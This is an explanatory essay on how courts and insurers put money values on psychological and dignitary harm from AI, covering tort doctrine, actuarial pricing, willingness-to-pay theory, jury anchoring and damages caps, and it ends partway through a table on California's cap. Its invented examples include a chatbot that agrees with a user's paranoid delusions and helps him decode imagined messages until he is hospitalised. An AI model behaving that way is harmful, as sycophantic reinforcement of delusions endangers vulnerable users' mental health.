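# How damages and insurance price dignitary and psychological harm from AI

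## What the harms are and why they are hard to price

Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another for a wrong. When the wrong leads to hospital bills or lost wages, the court can start from records of those losses. It has no such records for distress, humiliation or a ruined reputation, which lawyers call non-economic harm, but judges and juries have been putting sums of money on them for well over a century. AI systems now cause such harm too. The sums awarded affect how much a developer has reason to spend on prevention and how much an insurer would charge to cover the risk.

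Three invented cases show the range of harms. In the first, Daniel begins to suspect that his neighbours are sending him coded messages. Every night for two months he talks it over with a chatbot, whose replies agree with him and help him work out the code. He stops sleeping, loses his job and spends three weeks in a psychiatric ward.

Maria keeps the books for small firms and has never been charged with a crime. A prospective client types her name into an AI search tool and reads in the answer that she served time for embezzlement.

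Anna is a nurse. A former colleague uses an app to turn one of her holiday photos into a sexual image, then posts it in a group chat that half the hospital reads.

Daniel has suffered psychological harm, which ranges from passing distress to diagnosed illness, and his is at the severe end. Maria has suffered dignitary harm, an injury to a person's standing, privacy or self-respect. It can occur without illness or lost money, and she may not even know that it has happened. Anna has probably suffered both. The spread of the picture caused dignitary harm, and if she then has panic attacks, those are psychological harm. Economic harm is separate and covers Daniel's lost wages and hospital bill, and the fee Maria would have earned from the client who never called back.

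In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the American law professors Citron and Solove draw much the same lines. They list seven types of harm, with economic, reputational and psychological harm as separate types, and divide psychological harm into emotional distress (painful feelings) and disturbance (disrupted peace of mind). The list may have gaps, since *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), a study of self-reported privacy incidents, found harms that did not fit it, such as a loss of psychological safety.

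The separation matters because a claimant has to prove different things for each kind of harm. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, and lawyers call some torts "dignitary", including defamation, invasion of privacy, the deliberate infliction of emotional distress and offensive touching. Keating's review essay for Jotwell, *What Ever Happened to Dignity?* (2018), gives a clear example in the American case of Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel. A white maître d' snatched a plate from a Black patron's hand while throwing him out of a restaurant because of his race. The injury lay in the contempt this expressed, whether or not the patron was physically hurt.

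But American law has no general claim for injured dignity. Abraham and White, in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts*, the article Keating was reviewing, argue that courts protect dignity one type of claim at a time and that the common law's case-by-case method makes it hard to build a more unified approach. So Maria would sue for defamation and Anna perhaps for invasion of privacy, under rules that developed separately. *Re-imagining the Dignitary Torts* (2021) calls the differences between those rules unjustified and proposes a single test for all dignitary torts, requiring wrongful conduct that is highly offensive and does more than minor harm.

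For now, the differences can determine how much a claim is worth. Citron and Solove point out that American courts let victims of certain falsehoods, such as the claim that someone has a sexually transmitted disease, recover damages without evidence of loss. A victim who must prove damage to her reputation but can't may get nominal damages, typically one dollar.

### How a claim becomes a sum of money

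Negligence is the broadest route to damages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty, usually to take reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind that courts recognise. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between the two was direct enough. The second requirement typically depends on whether the defendant could have anticipated the injury.

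The company could contest every step of Daniel's claim. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe the general duty as one to prevent foreseeable *physical* injury, so a chatbot company can argue that it had no duty to protect him from psychological injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks courts should extend the duty to emotional and economic injury where a model behaves much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. Even if a court accepted that, Daniel would still have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and that this would have changed the course of his illness.

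Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if they were careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts a driver with someone who blasts rock with dynamite. The driver pays only for injuries caused by careless driving, while the blaster pays for injuries caused by the blasting, however careful the work was.

Product liability is the form of strict liability most likely to matter for software. A person injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller without proving carelessness, partly because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a business is often better able than a consumer to bear the loss or insure against it. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so the evidence is mostly about the chatbot rather than the developer's conduct,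 which is the main focus in a negligence case. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a product. American courts long resisted treating algorithms as products, but Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, finds that some have begun to let such claims proceed.

Anna's former colleague acted on purpose, so he committed an intentional tort, which exposes him to heavier damages. But if he has no savings, he is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what he owes, and her lawyer will look for a way to sue the company behind the app.

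A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. If a careless driver does $3,000 of damage to a fence, the award is $3,000. The claimant may also recover for non-economic harm, and in egregious cases the court can add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish the defendant.

A damages award compensates the victim by moving the cost of the injury to whoever is liable. It also deters people from causing injuries when prevention would cost them less than paying damages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who will have to pay for a $100 injury and could prevent it by spending $90. That person saves $10 by preventing it. If prevention costs $110, it is cheaper to let the injury happen and pay for it. On this economic view of tort law, that is the right result, since nobody should spend $110 to avoid a $100 loss.

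All of this depends on the court valuing the injury at $100. If it values the same injury at $60, the $90 precaution no longer pays, although it is still worth taking. A court is unlikely to be so far out about a fence, but nobody has an independent figure against which to check its valuation of Anna's humiliation. The two jobs can also call for different sums for the same injury.

### What an insurer has to know

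Many businesses buy liability insurance, which covers the cost of defending a lawsuit and any damages the policyholder owes. The insurer has to set the premium before it knows what the policy will cost it. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, contrasts this with selling a can of soup, whose maker knows the production cost before the sale.

So the insurer estimates, and it needs to know how often claims come and how large they are. Actuaries call these frequency and severity. In the textbook's example, 100,000 claims on 2 million insured units is a frequency of 5 percent, and if those claims cost $300 million in total, the severity is $3,000. The insurer's other costs go on top. In simplified form:

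premium = expected number of claims × average payout + defence costs + expenses + a margin for uncertainty

Defence costs are counted separately in the sum because they can be very large even if the defendant wins. Henson cites a case involving the oil company Anadarko in which defence costs passed $100 million. Expenses include sales commissions, salaries and taxes.

OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, an open textbook chapter on pricing, gives several rules for setting the margin. One adds an amount proportional to the standard deviation of losses, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. Two policies might each have expected losses of $1 million a year, one from a steady stream of small claims and the other from a single $20 million claim after nineteen years without any. An insurer following this rule charges more for the second policy because it has to hold capital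 against the bad year without knowing which year it will be.

The insurer also has to know whether many claims could arrive at once. It can safely base prices on average losses when it covers many similar risks that are independent of one another, as house fires in different cities mostly are, because with enough policies the average loss settles close to the expected one. The average is less reliable when losses are correlated, meaning that a single cause can hit many policyholders at once. Selling more policies does not help if they are all exposed to the same cause.

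Actuaries usually base these estimates on past claims, typically reviewing three to seven years of experience, according to OpenActTexts. There are few past claims for harm done by chatbots and recommendation algorithms because, as Henson recounts, American courts until recently dismissed most such cases early. Businesses therefore saw little reason to buy cover, and insurers saw little reason to design it. Some of this will improve with time, but four other difficulties are harder to resolve.

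### Four difficulties

These harms are hard to price most obviously because nobody buys or sells them, so a court cannot look up the going rate for a month of paranoia. *Intangible Damages in American Tort Law* (Rabin, 2016) quotes California's model jury instruction, under which jurors have no definite standard for setting reasonable compensation for pain, fear, anxiety and other distress, and must use their judgment. An insurer then has to guess what a jury will award.

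Insurers have long been uneasy about mental injury. Henson quotes a 1994 article on the fear that covering mental health care like other medicine would drain funds into a "bottomless pit", and she finds a similar worry behind the common practice of excluding emotional harm without physical injury from liability policies. The Colorado Supreme Court has answered this kind of concern by pointing out that judges can cut excessive awards, that statutes cap some of them, and that juries exist to weigh such evidence. These safeguards limit the largest awards but are much less help in predicting an ordinary one.

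Causation is also uncertain, more so for psychological harm than for a broken leg. Daniel was suspicious of his neighbours before he ever opened the chatbot. He might have ended up in the ward without it, or a friend who argued with him might have kept him out, and a jury has no scan or blood test to settle the question. Outsiders can also rarely see why a model produced the reply it did. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the American Law Institute's work in this field, reports that this opacity has led many tort scholars to think it will ordinarily be infeasible to prove negligence or a defect. Weak proof helps insurers because fewer claimants win, but it also exposes them to long, expensive arguments between experts and a result that could easily be either nothing or several million dollars.

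Some victims never sue. Maria may never see the answer that lost her a client, and the client has no reason to mention it. Anna may decide that a lawsuit would draw more attention to the picture. Many others have a real injury that is too small to be worth a lawyer's time. Citron and Solove describe privacy violations that cause each of millions of people only annoyance or anxiety, and that mostly go without a remedy. This is diffuse harm, which is spread across people who each lose too little, or can prove too little, to sue alone. The product's maker therefore faces claims for only part of the harm the product does, and insurers base premiums on those claims. If one victim in a hundred sues, and the average award only covers that victim's own loss, the developer and its insurer pay for about a hundredth of the harm.

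The last difficulty is that one product can harm many people at once. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users does so in every conversation, and an update that makes it worse reaches all of them in the same week. Weil and colleagues add that if only a few companies continue to build the most advanced models, many applications may suffer from the failure of a single model, so an insurer that covers fifty different businesses could find that they all depend on the same one.

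The number of people affected can by itself make a harm hard to price. On his site, TeachPrivacy, Solove observes that when tens of millions of people are affected, even small damages for each could put a company out of business while giving the individual victim very little. An insurer that bases its premium on past claims will therefore charge too little while hardly anyone sues. Once lawyers find a way to bring the claims together, thousands can arrive in a single year, with no sign of them in the earlier record.

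## Why deterrence and insurance call for different awards

Suppose a chatbot carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a mental illness like Daniel's, and each case costs the victim $20,000 in treatment and lost wages. Suppose also that users who know about the risk would each pay $30 to remove it. Ten thousand users would together pay $300,000 to prevent, on average, one illness. They therefore value preventing that illness at $300,000, although its financial cost is only $20,000. This measure, which economists call willingness to pay, values a harm by what people would give up to reduce the risk of it.

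The company could remove the risk with a safeguard that costs $10 per user. Users would willingly pay that, but a company that thinks only about lawsuits will compare the $10 with the damages it expects to pay. If courts award $20,000 per illness, it expects to pay $2 per user and saves $8 by leaving the safeguard out. If they award $300,000, it expects to pay $30 per user and saves $20 by adding the safeguard. For deterrence, the award should therefore cover the whole loss, including the part that isn't financial.

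Damages also work as a kind of insurance. The company passes the expected cost of awards on to its customers, so everyone pays slightly more and the few who fall ill collect. Most legal economists think damages should match the insurance a rational, fully informed customer would buy if tort law did not exist (Avraham 2005, *Should Pain-and-Suffering Damages be Abolished from Tort Law?*). That customer would want the $20,000, but economists have argued for decades about whether they would want any of the other $280,000.

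### Insurance against losses that money cannot repair

People insure their houses because a dollar is worth more to them after a fire, when they are poorer and need to rebuild, than before it. If an insurer sells cover at a fair price, meaning that the premium equals the expected payout, a rational buyer adds cover until one more dollar would be worth the same after the loss as before it. With any further cover, the buyer would give up money when it is worth more to receive it when it is worth less.

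Distress by itself does not make anyone poorer, but it might change how much a dollar is worth to them. A dollar might be worth more if it can buy comfort, or less if the person is too depressed to leave the house and enjoy a holiday they had saved for. Arrow (1973), in *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles*, developed a theory of insurance for cases where the value of money to a person depends on what has happened to them. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, extended this kind of analysis to irreplaceable things, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a spouse.

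Cook and Graham give each person two utility functions, which measure how well off the person is at each level of wealth, W. Call them H(W) for a healthy person and I(W) for an ill one, with H always the higher. The best amount of cover is the one at which

H′(wealth if healthy) = I′(wealth if ill)

where the prime stands for the value of one more dollar. A person can meet this condition and still be much less happy when ill.

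A simple version of one of Cook and Graham's examples uses H(W) = ln(2W) and I(W) = ln(W), where ln is the natural logarithm. Falling ill is then as bad as losing half one's wealth. But because ln(2W) = ln(2) + ln(W), the illness lowers a person's utility by ln(2) whether they are rich or poor, and it doesn't change the value of the next dollar. This person will insure the $20,000 but buy no cover for the suffering, however bad it is.

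If the person's savings and future earnings total $400,000 and insurance covers the bills, the suffering has four different values, depending on which question is asked.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| How much cover against the suffering would this person buy at a fair price? | $0 |
| How much would they pay to escape the illness if it were otherwise certain? | $200,000 |
| How much is prevention worth per illness when the risk is small? | about $277,000 |
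| How much money would make them as happy ill as healthy? | $400,000 |

The $277,000 is $400,000 multiplied by ln(2). With the $20,000 of bills added, it comes to about $297,000, or very nearly $30 per user. Cook and Graham prove that the four values always come in this order for anything that people would pay more to keep as they got richer, which they think is true of most irreplaceable things. They also derive a formula for the value of prevention. In words:

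value of prevention = cover the person would buy + (utility if healthy − utility if ill) ÷ value of one more dollar

The last term is the dollar value of the unhappiness that remains after the insurance has paid out. A company should count it when deciding on a safeguard, but a rational person will not count it when deciding how much insurance to buy.

An award can also be too high for deterrence. Making this victim as happy as before would take $420,000, including the bills. Cook and Graham point out that full compensation of this sort leads firms to spend more on safety than it is worth.

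The unwanted cover does no damage if the safeguard works perfectly, because nobody falls ill and the company pays nothing. But suppose the safeguard only halves the risk. With awards of $300,000, the company still installs it, spending $10 per user to cut its expected liability from $30 to $15. That makes users $5 better off. The remaining $15 goes into the price, though, and $14 of it pays for cover against suffering that users would not have chosen. They still get some benefit from this cover, because an ill person can spend the money. By the same logarithms, the extra $280,000 is worth about as much to the victim as $212,000 would be if each dollar kept its ordinary value, so the $14 buys about $10.60 of benefit. Users therefore gain $1.60 overall, but the gain disappears if lawyers and insurers absorb more than about 11 cents of each dollar of this cover.

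If the safeguard costs $3 instead of $10, the same award leaves users $8.60 better off before those costs. Large awards are therefore easier to defend when a company has failed to take cheap precautions than when most of the harm will happen anyway.

In principle a court could avoid the conflict by charging the company $300,000, giving the victim $20,000 and sending the rest to the state. But victims would then have much less reason to sue, and too few of them sue already.

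### Whether people want the cover

Avraham counts Calfee and Rubin (1992), in *Some Implications of Damage Payments for Nonpecuniary Losses*, among the scholars who think people would rather not pay for insurance against pain and suffering. George Priest, Alan Schwartz and Robert Cooter reached similar conclusions from what people buy. The usual example is that parents seldom insure their children's lives, though few losses could hurt them more. If these scholars are right, damages for suffering force customers to buy insurance they would decline if it were sold separately. Rubin has also argued that regulation and concern for reputation deter companies too, so damages don't have to provide all the deterrence. That is less reassuring for someone like Maria, because a false answer that nobody reports won't hurt a company's reputation.

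In *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Accidents*, Croley and Hanson (1995) argue that rational consumers might well want insurance against nonpecuniary losses, but that several obstacles keep this demand from showing in the market. In Avraham's account of the argument, people are bad at imagining life after an injury, and there are too many possible injuries to write a policy for each. Insurers also struggle to verify pain, and parents face strong disapproval if they stand to gain from a child's death. Even so, Croley and Hanson found that 14 percent of ordinary life insurance policies covered children under fifteen, with an average benefit of $22,000.

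They also point to accident insurance, which pays a fixed sum for death or a lost limb. Its buyers often have other policies for medical bills and lost income, so the extra money looks like payment for the loss itself. The economist Patricia Danzon found that 57 percent of the American workforce had such insurance, but took the small sums involved as a sign of low demand. This is decent evidence that people will insure against more than their bills, but weak evidence that they would insure against humiliation or paranoia, which are harder for an insurer to verify than a lost limb.

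Kip Viscusi and William Evans tried to measure how injuries change the value of money to the people injured. In one study they asked chemical workers how much extra pay they would need to handle hazardous substances, and in another they asked consumers what they would pay for a safer toilet cleaner or insecticide. They concluded that serious injuries make an extra dollar less valuable and minor ones make it more valuable, which would mean that people want insurance for suffering only when the injury is minor. Avraham doubts that the studies separate the two kinds of injury. One of the substances that Viscusi and Evans treated as only an eye irritant can damage the lungs and has killed people.

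Avraham instead asked people to choose their cover. In the first of two experiments, 120 undergraduates at the University of Michigan imagined buying roller-skate padding, a computer monitor, a saw and car tyres, each of which might injure them, and having no other right to compensation. For each product, they stated how much they would pay for insurance against medical bills and lost wages, and how much for insurance against pain and suffering. Avraham then ran a similar experiment with 121 first-year law students at Northwestern University, who were told that an independent insurer would receive the premiums, so they had no reason to buy cover to put pressure on the manufacturer.

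After Avraham removed confused and extreme answers, 114 participants remained in one experiment and 110 in the other. In each experiment, about 89 percent bought both kinds of insurance or neither, and most offered exactly the same price for the two. The share of law students who wanted pain-and-suffering cover ranged from 52 percent for a facial cream that might burn the skin to 79 percent for a trampoline that might cause brain damage.

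These results are good evidence that people have some interest in such cover. But the questionnaire put a dollar figure on the pain, which made it look much like a financial loss. And 69 percent of the law students wanted the cover for tyres whose failure could put the driver in a coma, a state in which money is almost useless. The experiments don't settle whether people want something from insurance that the economic theory leaves out, such as recognition that they have suffered, or whether the students just did not think carefully about being in a coma.

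Even the $20,000 may be more insurance than people need from a court award. Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that victims often have health insurance already, so a company's liability insurance covers the same injury a second time and customers pay for both. Strict liability for AI would greatly increase this duplication, and Geistfeld argues that it could leave potential victims worse off unless the gain in product safety justified the expense. This objection is serious where most of the award goes on treatment, but it matters much less for the $280,000, because few people have a policy that pays for distress.

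### When few victims sue

The example so far assumes that every victim sues and wins. If only one in ten does, the $10 safeguard costs more than it saves in damages, but a court can restore the incentive to adopt it by multiplying the award by ten.

| Award to each successful claimant | Share of victims who win damages | Expected liability per user | Does the $10 safeguard pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
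| $20,000 | all | $2 | no |
| $300,000 | all | $30 | yes |
| $300,000 | one in ten | $3 | no |
| $3,000,000 | one in ten | $30 | yes |

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) base their theory on this problem. For deterrence, they would ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. They set total damages by multiplying compensatory damages by one over the probability that the injurer has to pay. Here the total is $3 million, with $300,000 in compensatory damages and $2.7 million in punitive damages.

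On this theory, it doesn't matter how outrageous the conduct was. Damages need no multiplier when a company openly injures people who are certain to sue, but they need a large one when a company's ordinary carelessness goes unnoticed nine times out of ten. The theory therefore fits harms like Maria's well, but those are also the harms for which a court has the least idea what the multiplier should be. Setting it would require an estimate of how many people an AI search tool has falsely described as criminals, including those who never found out. If one in twenty victims claims successfully and the court assumes one in ten, the company pays only half of what it should.

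The award can also raise the share of victims who sue. A $3 million verdict helps lawyers attract clients, and once half of the victims sue, a tenfold multiplier makes the company pay five times the harm. The multiplier also works badly as insurance. If one victim in ten sues, that victim receives far more than anyone would have insured for, while the other nine get nothing and customers pay for the award.

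A multiplier also has no effect on a company that the original damages would already bankrupt. The illnesses in the example could instead come together, with a 1 in 100 chance that a bad update makes 1 in 100 users ill. Each user still faces a 1 in 10,000 risk. With a million users, the update would cause 10,000 illnesses and $3 billion in damages, so the expected liability is still $30 per user. But a company worth $500 million can lose only that much. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 per user, so the company will not spend $10 per user to avoid it.

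Liability insurance might help with this. An insurer that would have to pay a large share of the $3 billion has a reason to charge for the risk and to insist on the safeguard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, weighs this against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Insurance makes a product safer only if the insurer's pressure outweighs that tendency. The insurer can charge careless firms more, refuse to cover them or leave them to pay part of each claim, but only if it can tell which firms are careless.

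Trout is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophes than for small risks and accidents to a product's own users, where customers and competition already give firms some reason to be careful. Most of the distress that chatbots cause their users falls into the second group. A faulty update that makes thousands of people ill at once is more like a catastrophe, at least for a company that could not pay for the harm. Such a company also has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, since much of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

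### Setting awards by willingness to pay

A court that wants to deter needs a way to calculate the $300,000 award. In *Placing a Price on Pain and Suffering*, Geistfeld (1995) proposes that juries base it on what people would have paid to remove the risk before anyone was hurt. If they would have paid $30 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, dividing $30 by 1/10,000 gives $300,000. Geistfeld argues that the method would suit all tort cases and give reasonably accurate results despite gaps in the data.

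After a terrible injury, there may be no sum that would make the victim as happy as before, so a jury looking for one has no upper limit. Valuing the risk beforehand avoids this problem, because people do accept small risks for money. Michael Moore and Viscusi found that American workers earned an extra $43.40 a year, in 1981 dollars, for each additional death per 100,000 workers. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives a value of $4.34 million for preventing one death.

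The multiplication is valid only if people respond to risk in proportion, and Avraham notes that they do not. A reduction from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 may be worth much more or much less to them than a reduction of the same size elsewhere on the scale. Avraham's experiments give a stronger reason for caution. In the first, the cover had an expected payout of $1 for every product, yet typical buyers offered 6 to 8 percent of the product's price for cover on the monitor or the tyres, and 15 to 25 percent for the padding or the saw. That is at least $48 for the $800 tyres and at most $10 for the $40 padding.

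If chatbot users behave the same way, their $30 might mostly reflect the $200 price of a subscription. Dividing it by the risk would still produce $300,000, but a court would learn very little about the illness from that number. Wages are better evidence than questionnaires in this respect, since workers make real choices about jobs. There is no similar record of people accepting a known risk of a chatbot-induced delusion in return for a known discount.

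### Whether people get used to an injury

Even people who answer carefully may mispredict how they would feel after an injury. People who become disabled often recover some of their earlier happiness, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation, and those who have not been through it tend to underestimate the recovery. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that juries also overestimate how long unhappiness lasts.

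Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007), in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, accept the psychology and use it to argue against hedonic damages, which compensate for lost enjoyment of life rather than physical pain or mental anguish. Lawyers win these damages by presenting a disabled client as a tragic figure, and some courts have spoken of the loss of being a "whole person". Bagenstos and Schlanger reply that disabled people generally rate their own lives much higher than other people rate those lives. They attribute any loss of enjoyment mainly to physical pain and the opportunities that society closes off. In their view, hedonic damages reinforce pity and make it harder for the injured person to adjust.

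Bagenstos and Schlanger think the law should respect what disabled people report about their own lives here, despite the objection that people may learn to be content with an injustice and that a court should not let the injurer benefit from the victim's resilience. They agree that contentment of this kind is sometimes a bad guide to policy. They would still have courts award damages for physical pain, medical care, personal assistance and the often expensive changes that let someone take part in ordinary life, and they expect that this might come to more than victims usually receive now.

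Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, followed people who became disabled and estimated that they regained roughly 30 to 50 percent of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. They called the calculations illustrative. If the chatbot's users had ignored adaptation entirely, and it would actually reduce the suffering by this much, the $280,000 would shrink to between $140,000 and $196,000. With the bills added back, preventing an illness would be worth between $160,000 and $216,000, or $16 to $21.60 per user, so the $10 safeguard would still be worth buying.

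Findings about disability also may not apply well to mental illness. Someone who loses the use of their legs can become happy again without walking. For someone with severe depression, the unhappiness is a large part of the injury, so becoming happy again looks more like recovery than adaptation. A court would do better to ask a psychiatrist how long Daniel's illness is likely to last than to apply an average from people with other conditions. Bagenstos and Schlanger's argument hardly applies to Anna, because American courts would usually class her humiliation as mental anguish.

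### Why dignitary harm is different

The argument that large awards force people to buy cover they do not want is weaker for Anna and Maria than for Daniel. Daniel used the chatbot, so he paid for any unwanted cover included in its price. Anna never used the app that made the picture, and Maria had no dealings with the search tool, so the users of those products would pay for Anna's and Maria's cover. Avraham thinks the insurance test can extend to strangers by asking whether potential victims would pay the premium themselves if such a policy existed. That is a reasonable way to estimate what the cover is worth to Anna, but it does not show that a large award forces her to buy anything.

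Another problem with willingness to pay is that it depends on wealth. In the logarithmic example, a person with $400,000 valued preventing the suffering at $277,000. A person with $40,000 who would suffer just as much would value preventing it at only $27,700, because each dollar they give up hurts ten times more. A company that followed those figures would protect rich people from humiliation before poor ones. A court could, and probably should, use an average figure for everybody, but it would then be relying on a principle of equal standing that doesn't come from anyone's willingness to pay.

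Consent is harder to deal with. Suppose that Anna would have paid $500 to stop her former colleague from making the picture, and that making it was worth $600 to him. If damages are simply a price, a court should charge him $500, and he will make the picture and pay. Most people would say that this misses what he did wrong. He had no right to use her body that way without asking, and she should not have had to outbid him to prevent it.

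The court could instead ask how much money Anna would have accepted to give permission. She may well answer that no sum would be enough, in which case Cook and Graham's theory treats the required compensation as infinite. They avoid infinite values by looking at small risks, which people do trade for money. That can work for the company behind the app, since it exposes many people to a small risk of ending up in such a picture, and one could ask them what they would pay to reduce it. But the colleague picked Anna out and did it to her, so there was no earlier small risk from which a court could work out a price.

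## American jury awards for pain and suffering, and the caps on them

American courts ask jurors to award what a reasonable person would think fair for pain and suffering, not what people would have paid to avoid the risk. Duarte v. Zachariah (1994), one of the rulings behind California's jury instructions, also rules out the amount a person would accept to suffer the harm. Jurors hear a short instruction and the lawyers' suggested figures, then choose a sum, which the judge can reduce. Most states have at some point passed damages caps, which are legal maximums, usually on the non-economic part of an award.

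### From the instruction to the award

California's current jury instruction on non-economic harm, *CACI No. 3905A* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), lists the harms a claimant can seek damages for, including physical pain, disfigurement, anxiety and humiliation, and leaves the amount to the jurors' judgment and common sense. To recover damages for future suffering, a claimant must prove that it is reasonably certain to happen. The claimant's own testimony can be enough to prove ordinary distress.

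Jurors also lack the comparisons that most people would use to price something unfamiliar. Lawyers cannot tell them what other juries awarded for similar injuries (Avraham 2006, *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages*). Courts also stop lawyers from asking jurors how much money they would want if the injury had happened to them, an appeal known as the golden rule. Edward McCaffery and colleagues found that getting jurors to imagine being the claimant roughly doubles awards for pain and suffering.

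Some courts allow a per diem argument, in which the lawyer proposes a rate for each day of suffering and multiplies it by the number of days. If Daniel's lawyer proposes $100 a day and his illness lasts a year, the total is $36,500. If it lasts forty years, the total is $1.46 million. A daily rate that sounds modest can therefore produce a large total, depending on how long the psychiatrists expect him to be ill.

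The unit of time matters too. In an experiment described in *All anchors are not created equal*, 180 people eligible for jury service read about an injury for which the defendant was already liable. Some saw no request for damages. Others saw a request for $175,000, or for $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month over two years. These all come to nearly the same total:

$10 × 24 hours × 730 days = $175,200

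People who saw the hourly rate or the lump sum awarded more than people who saw the monthly rate or no request. Awards also varied more under the hourly rate than under the monthly one. A lawyer can therefore raise the likely award by stating the same total as an hourly rate or a lump sum instead of a monthly rate.

After the verdict, the judge can cut the award through remittitur. The traditional test is whether the amount "shocks the conscience". If it does, the judge orders a new trial unless the parties agree to a different figure, which they nearly always do. New York's appeal courts use a less demanding test and can step in when an award is materially too high or too low. Judges may know what was awarded in similar cases, so their review can make awards more consistent, but it can't guide the jury because it happens after the verdict.

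### The effect of the amount requested

The amount a claimant's lawyer asks for strongly affects the award. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just heard. *Countering the Plaintiffs Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) quotes Chapman and Bornstein's 1996 conclusion that "the more you ask for, the more you get," and reports that numerous studies have found the effect regardless of how strong the evidence was.

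Asking for more money probably raises awards only up to a point. Marti and Wissler gave mock jurors requests of $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million for pain and suffering. According to *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, an article for trial lawyers in Plaintiff Magazine, average awards were lowest after the $1.5 million request and higher after the $15 million one, but jurors thought $25 million was overreaching.

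Judges are open to the same influence. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) describes a study in which Jeffrey Rachlinski, a Cornell law professor, asked Canadian trial judges to set pain-and-suffering damages in a hypothetical case. The half who were reminded that Canada caps such damages at $300,000 awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the other half. So a cap could raise ordinary awards while cutting the largest ones, at least where the person setting the award knows about it.

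In an experiment reported in *From Meaning to Money*, large numbers raised awards and small numbers lowered them when the numbers were meaningful to the decision. When they weren't, large and small numbers led to similar awards. The paper suggests giving jurors meaningful figures to help them decide on awards.

Behrens, Silverman and Appel, in *Summation Anchoring*, would rather have courts and legislatures restrict inflated requests. All three are lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that mainly defends companies. They point out that courts often reduce the resulting awards after trial, which wastes much of the effort. That complaint seems fair, but a jury that heard no request would still have to decide what Anna's humiliation was worth, and it might start from some other number, such as her therapy bill.

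### How well severity predicts an award

In 1989 Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein published a study of how closely jury awards follow the severity of the injury. As Avraham recounts, they took awards in personal injury cases from Florida and Kansas City and graded each injury on a nine-point scale that insurance regulators had published for malpractice claims. Severity was the best single predictor of the award, explaining about 40 percent of the variation, and average awards rose with the grade of injury.

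Removing 40 percent of the variance would still disappoint an insurer. Variance is an average of squared distances, so the typical error would shrink by only about 23 percent. Awards for the most serious permanent injuries varied more than a hundredfold, from about $147,000 to $18.1 million.

There are good reasons for part of that range. Bovbjerg and his co-authors accept that differences in age, income and medical costs may account for some of it. Avraham adds that the scale puts deafness, the loss of an eye and the loss of a kidney in the same grade, though a jury might sensibly value them differently. Jury instructions also vary between states, and awards from smaller juries vary more. These reasons less easily explain why ten awards for non-financial loss after a single event, the Korean Air Line disaster, ranged from zero to $1.4 million.

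The uncertainty also affects cases that settle. Jeffrey O'Connell, a legal scholar, described a hospital that offered $85,000 to settle an infant's claim and raised the offer to $425,000 after ten days of trial. While the jury was deliberating, the hospital agreed to pay $500,000. It then learned that the jury had been about to reject the claim.

Insurers charge more when they are unsure how likely or how large losses will be. Avraham cites surveys in which actuaries and underwriters said they would add an "ambiguity premium" in such cases.

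### Proposals to grade awards by severity

Judges in England use published scales to set awards for pain and suffering. Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein proposed a looser system for American juries, with minimum and maximum awards that depend on the severity of the injury and the victim's age. These limits would protect victims from unusually low awards and defendants from unusually high ones.

Avraham objects that making awards more uniform does not necessarily make them correct. If the ranges were too low, defendants would know it in advance and have too little reason to prevent injuries. Someone would also have to choose the floors and ceilings, and jurors would have to apply a complicated scheme. No state had adopted such a scheme by 2006.

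Under Avraham's alternative, the court would multiply the victim's medical costs by a number that depends on the victim's age. The jury could depart from the result where justice required it. With a multiplier of three, $20,000 in medical costs would lead to an award of $60,000 for pain and suffering.

Setting awards as a multiple of medical bills would be cheap to administer and easy to predict, but it assumes that suffering rises with those bills. The formula would give Daniel something because he has a hospital bill, but it would give Maria nothing because she has no medical bills. She would receive an award only if the jury were willing to ignore the formula, which would bring back the unpredictability it is meant to remove.

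### California's cap

In 1975, California capped non-economic damages in medical malpractice cases at $250,000 because malpractice premiums were rising and legislators feared that doctors would retire early. The cap did not limit compensation for medical bills or lost wages.

California's cap on noneconomic malpractice damages did not rise with inflation. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, calculates that prices rose about fivefold between 1975 and late 2021, so a cap with the same purchasing power would have been $1.257 million. A cap that kept pace with household incomes would have been about $1.5 million.

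The state has since begun to raise the limit. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* gives the schedule:

| Type of case | Cap in 2023 | Cap by 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient survived | $350,000 | $750,000 |
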